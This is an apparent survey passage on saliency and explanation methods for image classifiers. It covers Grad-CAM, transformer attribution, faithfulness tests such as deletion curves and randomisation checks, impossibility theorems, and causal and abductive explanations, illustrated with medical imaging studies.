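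Grad-CAM users must similarly choose a layer. Shallow layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that they produce maps that separate classes less well, so most users choose the last convolutional layer. If that layer has a 7 by 7 grid for a 224 by 224 image, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and the map cannot show anything smaller, whatever formula is used for the weights. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that adding a finer layer starts to help when the object occupies fewer than about four cells. In their experiments, combining layers raised the share of maps whose brightest point fell on the target by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects, but by only 1 point for the largest.

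Users also choose which output to explain. Selvaraju and colleagues differentiate the score before softmax, whereas Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues differentiate the probability. The gradient of the probability p_c is p_c × (∇s_c − Σ_j p_j ∇s_j), so it subtracts support shared with rival classes. Fur, for example, may raise the scores for all dog breeds and cancel out in the map for one breed. When the classifier is almost certain, p_c is close to 1, the terms in the brackets nearly cancel, and the gradient almost vanishes, which is another case of saturation, this time caused by the softmax function.

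### Vision transformers

A vision transformer turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers, called a token, instead of computing convolutional feature maps. It also adds a class token, which belongs to no part of the image and collects information from the other tokens. Each layer mixes information between tokens in proportions called attention weights, and a small network then processes each token separately. The score usually depends only on the final state of the class token.

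Methods that use only inputs and outputs, such as occlusion, LIME and RISE, work on transformers unchanged, as does integrated gradients, which needs only the gradient. Class activation mapping relies on an architecture that transformers lack. Grad-CAM, which belongs to the same family, can still run on a transformer if the user treats the tokens as cells and the numbers in each token as channels, although Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, conclude that methods of this family are no longer suitable. The user must choose carefully which layer to take the tokens from, because after the last attention layer the patch tokens no longer influence the class token and their gradients are zero. Chapagai and colleagues therefore used the tokens just before that layer, which formed a 20 by 20 grid.

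The resulting maps were poor. Chapagai and colleagues divided the share of each map that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied, so an even map would score 1. The median was between 1.55 and 1.67 for the positive findings of a convolutional network and between 0.98 and 1.21 for those of the transformer. Across images, this ratio correlated only weakly with the same ratio for LIME and SHAP (rank correlations of 0.08 to 0.22), while the ratios for LIME and SHAP correlated moderately with each other (0.51 to 0.62). The identity that ties the class activation map to the score does not hold here either, because there is no pooling layer before the score.

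Attention consists of weights between patches, which attention rollout combines into a map. It averages the weights in each layer over the layer's parallel units, called heads, and adds the identity matrix because each token also carries its old content forward. It then multiplies the matrices of all layers together, and the row for the class token gives one number per patch. This calculation doesn't depend on the class being explained, so a photograph of a cat and a dog gets the same map for "cat" as for "dog". Attention weights also measure only how much information moves between tokens, not what the information is or what the small network in each layer does with it.

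Researchers have tried to repair this in two ways, one of which is to improve the attention map. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) follow each head through the layers separately, because heads respond to different things and averaging blurs them. For each head, they keep only the values that exceed the mean by a set number of standard deviations. They then add up the heads, giving more weight to those with a strong peak. In a second version, they first multiply the attention weights by the gradient of a class score, which makes the map specific to that class. The choice of threshold also changes the map, since a higher one leaves fewer patches and a cleaner image even if the network used the patches that were removed.

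The other way is to carry the score back through every operation in the network, as layer-wise relevance propagation does. Its original rules do not cover the products of activations in attention, the softmax function, or the rescaling of tokens between layers. AttnLRP, published in 2024, adds rules for these operations, so its maps cover the whole network, not just the attention. Ayyar and colleagues compared AttnLRP with Grad-CAM, rollout, two gradient-based methods and two versions of their own on photographs of Mexican buildings. The score fell least when they removed the patches that Grad-CAM ranked highest, and their own class-specific version did best.

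## Whether saliency maps show what the model used

Ayyar and colleagues could rank seven kinds of saliency map, but they had no correct map to compare them with. People can check a classifier's predictions against the labels they gave the test images, but they can't label the evidence it used. Even if they outline a tumour, the evidence that the classifier relies on is internal and need not coincide with the outline, as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out. Saliency maps are used because that evidence is hard to read directly from the weights.

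Researchers therefore test saliency maps indirectly. They compare the maps with outlines drawn by people, delete the highest-ranked pixels and check whether the classifier's output changes, or randomize the network's weights and check whether the map changes. A map can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### Agreement with human outlines

The simplest localisation test, the pointing game, counts a hit if the brightest point of the map lies inside a region G that a person has marked. The energy score is the share of the map's total value that falls inside G, Σ_{u∈G} S(u) / Σ_u S(u), where S(u) is the map's value at pixel u, with negative values set to zero. Intersection over union keeps only the pixels above a threshold, then divides the area they share with G by the area the two cover together.

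All three scores depend on the size of the target. A uniform map's energy score equals the share of the image that G covers, so Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues divide the energy score by that share and call the result lift. In PASCAL VOC 2012, a later edition of the collection with the tagged horses, the boxes around objects cover 44% of the image on average, and the peak of Grad-CAM fell inside the box in 89% of images. On brain scans, where tumours covered about 3% of the image, the peak fell inside the tumour in only 20% of images. Large boxes also distort intersection over union, because a diffuse map covers more of the box than a concentrated one does.

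Even with a correction for size, these scores measure plausibility. A faithful map of the horse classifier would peak on the source tag and count as a miss, while an unfaithful map that peaked on the horse's head would count as a hit. Something similar may have happened with the brain scans. Two types of tumour, gliomas and meningiomas, were similar in size, but the median lift of the method in *SVD-Fusion CAM* was 1.73 for gliomas and 4.20 for meningiomas. Meningiomas have sharp edges, whereas gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue, so the classifier may have used swelling outside the radiologist's outline. If so, a faithful map would score low on gliomas because it highlighted that swelling. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation. One way to check it would be to erase the swelling and see whether the classifier's score falls.

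A high score is also weak evidence, because photographers centre their subjects and organs have fixed places. Jaheen (2026) reports in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* that a map of typical lesion locations, which involves no classifier, can outscore trained classifiers.

### Deleting and restoring pixels

Deletion and insertion curves, which Petsiuk and colleagues popularised with RISE, need no human outlines. In the deletion test, a program removes pixels from most to least salient and records the class score after each step. If the map ranks the pixels well, the score falls early and the area under the curve is small. In the insertion test, the program starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good map produces a large area. For the horse classifier, the deletion test would correctly give a good score to a map that ranked the source tag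 highest, since deleting the tag would lower the class score at once. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area.

However, the two curves measure different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, analyse a simpler pair of scores for a selected set of features R. Sufficiency is s(x) minus the score when only R remains, and lower is better. Comprehensiveness is s(x) minus the score when only R is removed, and higher is better. Shanklin et al. prove that these criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

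For example, suppose a classifier gives a whole horse a score of 1.0, the head alone 0.5, the torso alone 0.2, the head and legs 0.6, and the legs and torso 0.9. One explanation selects the head and another the torso. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank them differently, even without measurement error. The head is better by sufficiency, because keeping only the head lowers the score by 0.5, compared with 0.8 for the torso. The torso is better by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score by 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the head.

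A third criterion, infidelity, applies to maps with numerical values. It is the average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])², where φ is the map and I is a random change to the image, so it measures how badly the map predicts changes in the score s. Which map has the lowest infidelity depends on the changes used. For example, the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) is saturated at x = 2, so tiny changes leave the score the same and the gradient, φ = 0, has zero infidelity. If the only change is I = 2, which sets the input to zero, the score drops by 1 and infidelity is zero at φ = 1/2, the average gradient along the path from zero to x.

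Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is not a fully specified requirement. Anyone who tests it must choose which altered inputs to compare, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results, and should justify those choices by the explanation's purpose. This seems right, so a claim such as "method A is more faithful than method B" is incomplete unless the test is specified.

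The choice of filler for deleted pixels can matter more than the choice of criterion. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and ran deletion tests on 116 scans. When they replaced patches with a black value far below anything in the scans, removing patches in random order gave an area of 0.355, and the best saliency method did little better, at 0.346. When they instead used attention masking, which removes a patch from the transformer's computation without replacing it, random order gave 0.512, while Grad-CAM and a gradient-weighted version of attention rollout both gave 0.336.

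| Order of removal | Black filler | White filler | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

This is probably because black patches disrupt the classifier wherever they are, so the score collapses whatever order they are added in. Poolpol and colleagues regard attention masking as the most principled option, although it too involves incomplete scans, and the network was trained on complete ones. They also found that part of Grad-CAM's advantage comes from explaining a single class. When they averaged its maps over all three classes, its area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the 0.413 for plain attention rollout.

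When deleting pixels lowers a classifier's score, the deletion may have removed evidence or made the image unlike those the classifier was trained on. One way to separate these causes is the ROAR benchmark, which deletes the pixels a saliency method ranks highest and trains a new network on the altered images. Several saliency methods did little better on ROAR than a random ranking. But the new network can learn to use whatever evidence is left, so ROAR measures what the data contain more than what the original classifier used.

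Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues encountered a milder form of the problem. On brain scans, their multi-scale maps had the best insertion area of all the methods, 0.847, but a worse deletion area than plain Grad-CAM, 0.510 against 0.465. They attribute the worse result to the deletion test, because altered MRI tissue is unlike anything in the training data. They may be right, since the disadvantage did not appear on ordinary photographs, but this explanation also favours their own method.

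Deletion areas are also hard to compare across classifiers or datasets, because they depend on the classifier's starting score. A curve that starts at 0.4 encloses less area than one that starts at 0.9, even if both maps are random. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) addresses this by comparing only cases with similar starting scores. If a method searches directly for the ranking with the best insertion and deletion areas, as the one in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does, a good area shows that the search worked and is not independent evidence that the map is faithful.

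### Randomising the weights or the labels

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in stages, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. Second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

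Adebayo and colleagues tried this on a large ImageNet network and on small networks for digits and clothing. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, as did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation to get a sharper picture. The maps from these two methods hardly changed, however much of the network the researchers randomised. Someone using them to debug a network would have seen nearly the same picture for a good network and a useless one.

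With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the values became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the absolute values still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph. This is because both methods multiply the gradients by the image, or by its difference from the baseline, so even gradients that are noise produce a noisy copy of the image. These methods therefore pass the test only if the user displays the signs.

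Adebayo and colleagues also ran an ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained network, and its output closely resembled some saliency maps. They showed why this happens in a network with a single convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the hidden units around it are active. Those units all behave alike in a patch of even colour but differ at an edge, so edges stand out whatever the weights are.

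Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images confounded the result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A trained network ought to have a map that highlights the digit, and a random network may have one too, because even random convolutions respond to shapes. Similar maps then reflect the task and do not prove that the method ignores the network. In causal terms, the task influences both the trained network and the images used for the test, so one should compare the maps across several tasks:

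Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] × P(T = t | X = x)

Here S(x; M) is the map for image x and network M, M_t is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The method depends on the network if Λ(x) is not zero.

The researchers built tasks in which they knew which object the network had to use. In one, a digit shared the image with a rectangle, a circle or nothing, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. In another, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave different maps for trained and random networks, and its maps highlighted the right object, as did the plain gradient's maps.

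This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network. The method is still unreliable on the ordinary photographs used in the 2018 test, where the map hardly changed and a user could not have told a trained network from a random one. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence also consists mainly of example pictures. They accept the principle behind the test but suggest that a careful version may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

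Passing the randomisation test is a weak result. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would produce a completely different map for every network and would pass perfectly. Failing is more informative, especially when randomising only the last layer makes no difference. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised the last layer of a brain scan classifier and measured the rank correlation between the old and new maps, where 1 means that the pixels keep the same order of importance. The correlation was 0.33 for Grad-CAM and 0.92 for LayerCAM, a related method that weights activations cell by cell. It was necessarily 1.00 for Eigen-CAM, which summarises the activations before the last layer and never uses the class score. Of the existing methods they compared, LayerCAM had been the best at pointing to the tumour.

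### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

People often use a saliency map to predict what the classifier would do if part of the image changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that integrated gradients and SHAP cannot in general support such predictions. Their theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity. Completeness means that the pixels' values add up to the difference between the classifier's scores for the image and for the baseline. The linearity condition applies when the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, and requires that each pixel get the value it would get from its own function alone.

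An attribution method that satisfies completeness can give a pixel the same attribution in two classifiers that respond in opposite ways to a small change in that pixel. Suppose the input is a single pixel with value x = 1, the baseline is 0, and the classifiers are f(t) = t and g(t), which equals 3t up to t = 0.5 and 2 − t after that. Both score 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires both attributions to be 1. Integrated gradients also gives 1 for g, because g has slope 3 for half the path and −1 for the other half, which averages to 1. But at x = 1, f has slope 1 and g has slope −1, so brightening the pixel slightly would raise f's score and lower g's.

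Functions that behave identically near the input can also receive different attributions. A function equal to t above 0.5 and 3t − 1 below it matches the first function near x = 1, but its score at the baseline is −1, so its attribution is 2. These examples extend to whole images by linearity, since a classifier may depend on only one pixel.

The general theorem needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood of x that the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near x with a function made of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this. Then, for any local behaviour and any number φ, some model behaves that way near x and has attribution φ.

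Now suppose a user wants to tell two behaviours apart, such as rising and falling, and applies some rule to the attributions. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the models that rise, and the sensitivity the lowest probability over all those that fall. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

for every such rule. Tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 and 0.5, already reaches this limit.

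The impossibility result concerns the worst case over a large class of models, so it does not prove that attributions mislead for the networks people train in practice. It does not apply when the model is known to be linear. It also does not rule out using attributions as shares of the score, because 1 is the correct share for both functions in the example. The result does not cover Grad-CAM, occlusion or RISE, because their values do not add up in the required way, so these methods need separate tests. For small enough changes, the plain gradient always gives the correct answer, by the definition of a derivative.

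Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of three image collections and used attributions to predict whether brightening or darkening a pixel would raise the score, and whether the pixel affected the score at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance, as did the gradient and LIME on images. This agrees with the theorem, but the test was harsh because it changed single pixels by up to a tenth of their range, whereas people usually look at regions of a map.

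Their remedy is to ask the classifier directly. To find out whether a pixel matters, a program can try n random values for it and check whether any of them changes the score by more than ε. If the score never changes by more than L times the change in the pixel, and the values lie within a distance δ, this test never raises a false alarm when the pixel has no effect, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

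1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and ten pixels take about 20,000 runs. This blind search is therefore impractical for a watermark of several thousand pixels. But someone who already suspects the watermark can remove it or paste it into another picture, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, and run the classifier once for each altered image. A saliency map may still help suggest what to suspect.

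### Correlated features and retraining

A different theorem concerns retraining the same kind of model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. They call a ranking "complete" when it orders every pair of features, which is unrelated to whether values add up to the score.

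The four-line proof starts with two features that carry nearly the same information. Training with one random seed can produce a model that relies more on the first, and training with another can produce an equally good model that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking must put the first feature higher for one model and the second higher for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A complete ranking cannot leave the two tied, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

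Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the attributions of about 25 models and reporting ties between features that the average cannot separate. Their work deals mainly with tables of data and the overall importance of each column, but neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so their order in a map is likely to change with retraining too. This is not a flaw in a map meant to explain one particular classifier, because a faithful map ought to change when the classifier does. The averaged ranking, however, may not describe any of the 25 models accurately. The theorem matters most to people who read a map as a fact about the disease or the animal in the picture.

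### Chest radiographs from three sites

Even without a full account of the classifier, a saliency map would be useful in hospitals if doctors could recognise a wrong diagnosis because its map highlights the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues tested this with their convolutional network and vision transformer, both trained on radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They evaluated 303,768 decisions per model, each about one of 12 findings on one radiograph, at the training hospital, Stanford Hospital, and two hospitals in Hanoi treated as one site. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the models flagged were false alarms, so there were many errors to detect.

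The maps located disease much less accurately than radiologists did. On 520 findings that radiologists had also located, the Grad-CAM peak fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

A hospital would not have outlines for new patients, so Chapagai and colleagues tried to detect errors using only their ratio of how concentrated a map is on the chest. They measured how well this ratio separated correct flags from false alarms using the area under the curve, which is the probability that a random correct flag has a higher value than a random false alarm (chance is 0.5). At the training hospital, the ratio scored 0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the transformer. The model's confidence, measured as the distance of its score from the decision threshold, scored 0.646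 and 0.660 respectively.

To test whether the ratio, a weak signal by itself, could add to stronger ones, Chapagai and colleagues built an error detector from confidence measures at the training hospital. They then added the ratio and applied both versions at all three sites. The confidence intervals exclude a gain in area above 0.011 for either model at any site. Adding the ratio reduced the area by 0.023 for the convolutional network in Hanoi.

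The loss in Hanoi occurred because the relationship between map concentration and errors reversed. At the training hospital, flags with maps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong than other flags of equal confidence, so the detector counted concentration against a flag. In Hanoi, concentrated maps were associated with correct flags. The same change appeared with LIME and SHAP, which suggests that Grad-CAM did not cause it. Much of the change probably reflects a different mix of findings, because at both sites the ratio was close to chance at separating correct from wrong flags within single findings. Refitting the detector on local data corrected the direction of the relationship but did not clearly improve the detection of false alarms. In three of the four combinations of model and new site, it improved the detection of missed findings by 0.024 to 0.052.

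The maps had passed the randomisation test, which showed that they depended on what the networks had learned. When Chapagai and colleagues replaced the last layer's weights with random ones, the new maps were almost uncorrelated with the old (0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer). The maps failed to reveal errors because a confident false alarm usually rests on strong evidence for the disease, and that evidence lies in the chest, as it does when the diagnosis is right, so even a perfectly faithful map could fail in the same way.

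Because the chest is a large target, a map centred on the wrong lung would count as plausible. A finer measure, or the disagreement between several methods, might work better. Chapagai and colleagues did not try attribution methods designed for transformers or study how radiologists use the maps. Still, they had fixed their main hypotheses in advance, and confidence was a usable warning at every site. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the convolutional network's flags cut the rate of false alarms from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it to 50%.

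### Dense breasts and the need for controls

When a saliency map misses the lesion, the cause may be the image, the classifier or the saliency method, and a hit rate alone does not show which. Jaheen tried to separate these causes in mammograms. Dense breast tissue looks white, as many tumours do, so it can hide them. In 1,345 malignant images, the peak of the Grad-CAM map was within 5 millimetres of the lesion in 44% of images of dense breasts and 58% of the others. Integrated gradients and occlusion showed similar gaps.

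Part of the gap came from differences in the kinds of cancer. In dense breasts, 59% of the lesions were calcifications, which are clusters of tiny specks, compared with 32% in other breasts, and all the methods located these less well than solid lumps. Jaheen compared the average saliency per pixel inside and outside the lesion, on a scale where each unit is a factor of two. Grad-CAM was 0.86 units worse in dense breasts, but only 0.15 worse after adjustment for the type and size of the lesion and similar factors. Occlusion was still 0.56 units worse after adjustment. This gap was statistically significant in the main analysis, but not when the adjustment could differ between methods, and most of it came from one of the three network designs. Density may affect which types of cancer doctors find, in which case the adjustment removes part of density's real effect.

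The controls are the most useful part of the study. A simple filter that marks small bright spots without a classifier was 0.44 units worse in dense breasts, so lesions there do stand out less. All three saliency methods had larger unadjusted gaps than the filter, but after correction for multiple tests the difference was significant only for occlusion. Networks with random weights showed no gap. A deletion test that filled the missing pixels by interpolating from their neighbours was positive in at least 94% of images, so the maps did tend to mark pixels that affected the score.

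As a last control, Jaheen filled in the lesion from the surrounding tissue, recorded how far the malignancy score fell, and subtracted the average fall from filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The difference was 0.34 smaller in dense breasts on the raw score scale, and 0.24 smaller after adjustment. The classifiers relied less on the lesion in those images, so some of the maps that missed it may have been faithful.

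## Sufficient, necessary and counterfactual parts of an image

Jaheen's last control tested one part of the image directly, without ranking pixels. Several research groups have based definitions of explanation on tests like this. A sufficient part of an image is a set of pixels that preserves the label when all other pixels are masked. A necessary part is a set of pixels whose masking changes the label while the rest of the image stays visible. A counterfactual image is a copy of the original changed as little as possible to get a different label.

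Anyone who can run the classifier can check whether a patch alone still gets the label "horse". An importance score is harder to check, because its meaning depends on the method that produced it. Sufficiency and necessity are also properties of sets of pixels, and a set can be sufficient or necessary even if no single pixel in it is.

### Two patches out of three

Suppose a classifier labels an image "bus" whenever at least two of three patches are visible: the windscreen, the front wheel and the rear wheel. If all three are visible, masking any one doesn't change the label, so occlusion gives each patch a value of zero. The Shapley value of each is 1/3, because a patch changes the label only if it is added second, which happens in a third of all orders. The three pairs of patches are the minimal sufficient parts, because two patches are enough for the label and one is not. The same pairs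 are the minimal necessary parts, because masking two patches changes the label and masking one does not.

Two other classifiers give the same Shapley values:

| The label holds if | Masking one patch | Shapley value of each | Minimal sufficient parts | Minimal necessary parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three patches are visible | changes the label | 1/3 | all three together | each patch alone |
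| at least two are visible | changes nothing | 1/3 | each pair | each pair |
| at least one is visible | changes nothing | 1/3 | each patch alone | all three together |

Someone who wants to know whether the classifier will still recognise a bus when a lamp post hides one wheel needs to know which parts of the image are sufficient or necessary for that label. But identifying these parts doesn't show how much each patch changes the label's probability. A patch that raises the probability of "bus" from 0.51 to 0.99 need not belong to any minimal sufficient part, because the classifier still labels the image "bus" without it.

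Fong and Vedaldi use gradients to search for small parts of an image that are necessary or sufficient for its classification. Let m(u) be 1 where a mask keeps pixel u and 0 where it removes it, and let f_c(m) be the score of class c for the masked image. Their "deletion game" searches for a necessary part by minimising λ Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + f_c(m), and their "preservation game" searches for a sufficient part by minimising λ Σ_u m(u) − f_c(m). The constant λ is the penalty for each pixel removed in the first game or kept in the second.

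Without safeguards, the search can lower the score by adding patterns that disrupt the network's prediction instead of removing the evidence. In one photograph, the mask left a pole intact and added sharp edges to the sky, and in another it added swirls along the rim of a cup. Fong and Vedaldi suppressed these patterns by learning a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, penalising differences between neighbouring cells and shifting the image slightly at random. The resulting masks look sensible, but the smoothing depends on a judgement about which changes to an image are natural.

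### Explanations with a logical guarantee

Researchers in knowledge representation, who study how to write down knowledge so that programs can reason with it, want a guarantee that does not depend on the filler. They treat the classifier N as an explicit function and the pixels as its features. Let v be the image and c its label. An abductive explanation is a minimal set X of features such that

for every image z, if z_i = v_i for all i in X, then N(z) = c.

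If X is an abductive explanation, the values of its pixels guarantee the label c, whatever the other pixels are. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of pixels Y such that some image z matches the original image v everywhere outside Y but the classifier N gives it a different label, so N(z) ≠ c. Every abductive explanation shares at least one pixel with every contrastive one. If X and Y had no pixels in common, changing only the pixels in Y could change the label while X stayed the same, which would contradict the guarantee.

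These sets are hard to compute because the guarantee must hold for every image. Ten free grey pixels with 256 possible values each allow about 10²⁴ fillings. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, point out that efficient methods need a classifier that is linear or monotonic (raising a feature never lowers the output), and image networks are neither. They also prove that deciding whether a set is such an explanation is co-NP-complete, so no efficient general algorithm is known. Even with unlimited computing power, a guarantee over all possible images would probably have to fix most of the photograph, because a free region large enough to hold a cow can be filled with a cow.

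In practice, the guarantee covers only images close to the original. *FAME* (2026), for instance, lets each free pixel move only slightly from its actual value. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) runs each check with a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove a property of a network for a range of inputs. A simple procedure fixes all the pixels, frees them one at a time, and fixes a pixel again if the verifier finds that the label could change. The result is minimal but not always the smallest. In an example from *FAME*, features 2 and 3 form a minimal explanation, although feature 1 alone would have been enough.

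A digit of 28 by 28 pixels needs 784 such queries, and a photograph of 224 by 224 needs 50,176, on a far larger network. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) reports that the running time of VeriX, an abductive tool, rose steeply as digits were resized from 10 by 10 up to 50 by 50 pixels. This happened even though the network had only two hidden layers of 50 units, kept small to reduce the number of time-outs.

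Restricting the distance also limits the explanation to pixels whose small changes could affect the label. If no small change anywhere in the image can alter the label, the minimal set is empty, even if the classifier depends heavily on the horse. These explanations are useful for studying robustness, but they give little information about what the classifier would do if the horse were gone.

The guarantee also makes the sets large. *EXP-CAM* (2025) compares abductive explanations of a three-layer digit classifier with sets found by an approximate search. The abductive sets cover large connected regions of the digit, while the approximate ones keep 1–2% of the pixels and preserve both label and confidence. Their smaller size does not establish *EXP-CAM*'s claim that they are more faithful, because a set that must preserve the label under every permitted change will normally be larger than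 one found by testing particular maskings.

### A causal definition and a black-box search

Hana Chockler, Joseph Halpern and David Kelly start from the theory of actual causality, which concerns what caused a particular event. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, illustrate it with arsonists who drop matches in a dry forest. If one match is enough to burn the forest and two arsonists each drop one, the two matches together are the cause, but neither is a cause by itself because the forest would have burned without it. If the fire needs two matches and the arsonists drop exactly two, each match is a cause. The bus classifier has the same structure as a fire that needs two matches when three are dropped.

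Formally, a set of variables with their actual values is an actual cause of an outcome if some other setting of those variables would have prevented the outcome, possibly with certain other variables held at their actual values, and no smaller set has this property. An explanation is a minimal set of values sufficient to bring about the outcome in every context the user chooses to consider. Wherever the explanation and the outcome both occur, at least part of the explanation must also belong to an actual cause. An explanation is therefore relative to the chosen contexts.

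For images, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reduce this to a simple model in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. Each pixel has a switch set to 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked, and the outcome is whether the classifier keeps its original label. They treat the switches as causally independent, because hiding a cat's ear does not alter the pixels of its eye. An explanation is a minimal sufficient part of the image. Each pixel also gets a "sufficient responsibility" of 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest explanation that contains it. In the bus example, every patch has a responsibility of 1/2. It would be 1 if any single patch were enough and 1/3 if all three were needed, so responsibility separates the three classifiers that Shapley values could not.

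Exact responsibility is intractable too, so their program, ReX, approximates it using only the classifier's answers:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles and run the classifier with each combination of them visible. There are 15 combinations, one of which is the whole image.
2. Give each rectangle a responsibility according to the combinations that kept the label, and divide the promising rectangles again. If two are needed together, keep one intact while dividing the other.
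3. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four have equal responsibility.
4. Repeat from 20 random starting divisions and average the results into a map.
5. Add pixels to a blank image, starting with the most responsible, until the classifier returns the original label.

The final set is sufficient, because the program has tested it on the classifier, but it may contain unnecessary pixels. On ImageNet photographs, the sets covered on average 3.3% of the image for ResNet50, a convolutional network, 2.9% for the newer ConvNeXt and 16.9% for a vision transformer. Chockler and colleagues also applied the last step to other methods' rankings. With ResNet50, the resulting sets covered 4.9% of the image for Grad-CAM, 6.5% for LIME, 10.3% for RISE and 40.6% for integrated gradients. ReX took about 6 seconds per image, and Grad-CAM took about 4 seconds, including the time to extract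 a sufficient set.

A tiny sufficient set can be fragile, in that adding more of the image can change the label. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that ResNet50 labels "ladybug" and a small set of its pixels that gets the same label. Adding a handful of other pixels from the photograph to that set changes the label to "eft", a young newt. Fong and Vedaldi saw a related effect when masking the back bumper of a truck raised the truck score from 0.717 to 0.850, so showing more of an object does not always raise its score.

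Small sufficient sets can also leave the classifier very unsure. In a picture of a washbasin, its confidence was 0.6 for the whole image and 0.04 for the sufficient part. Kelly and Chockler therefore define a complete explanation, which is both sufficient and necessary, and a 1-complete explanation, which also reproduces the original confidence. Averaged over three networks, ReX's sufficient explanations covered about 4% of the image and its 1-complete explanations 53%. The label the classifier gives after the complete part is removed can also be informative. ResNet50 labelled a colobus monkey without its muzzle as a guenon, another monkey, which suggests that it used the muzzle to choose between species.

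Kelly and Chockler also prove that a causal explanation that holds in all possible contexts is the same as an abductive explanation. They present this as combining the rigour of logic with a practical algorithm. But the proof concerns the definition, and in their experiments ReX replaced every masked pixel with zero. The pixel sets it found are not guaranteed to hold when masked pixels are filled in any other way, as the ladybug example shows.

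### Several explanations for one image

The bus classifier has three equally good explanations, and a program that returns only one leaves out the others. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, counted how often an image has more than one explanation. Their program, MultEX, places circular "searchlights" at random on a responsibility map. Each circle grows and moves towards pixels with higher responsibility until the part of the image inside it is enough for the label. MultEX then trims the surplus pixels and keeps a collection of non-overlapping sets. This takes about 15 seconds per image.

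For ResNet50, only 333 of 3,923 ImageNet photographs had a single explanation. When each explanation also had to keep 90% of the original confidence, 2,052 had only one, and a little under half still had two or more. The number of explanations therefore depends heavily on how confident the classifier must remain, but having more than one is common at either setting. In theory the number can be enormous. An image of n pixels can have up to "n choose n/2" minimal sufficient sets, and an entirely green image reaches this limit if the classifier checks whether at least half the pixels are green.

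The additional explanations can expose faults in the classifier. ResNet50 correctly labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket", and two of the sets that MultEX found included part of the racket. A third consisted of part of the player's shorts, and ResNet50's confidence was slightly higher for this set (0.25) than for the other two (about 0.23). Someone who saw only one of the first two sets would have concluded that the classifier relied on the racket.

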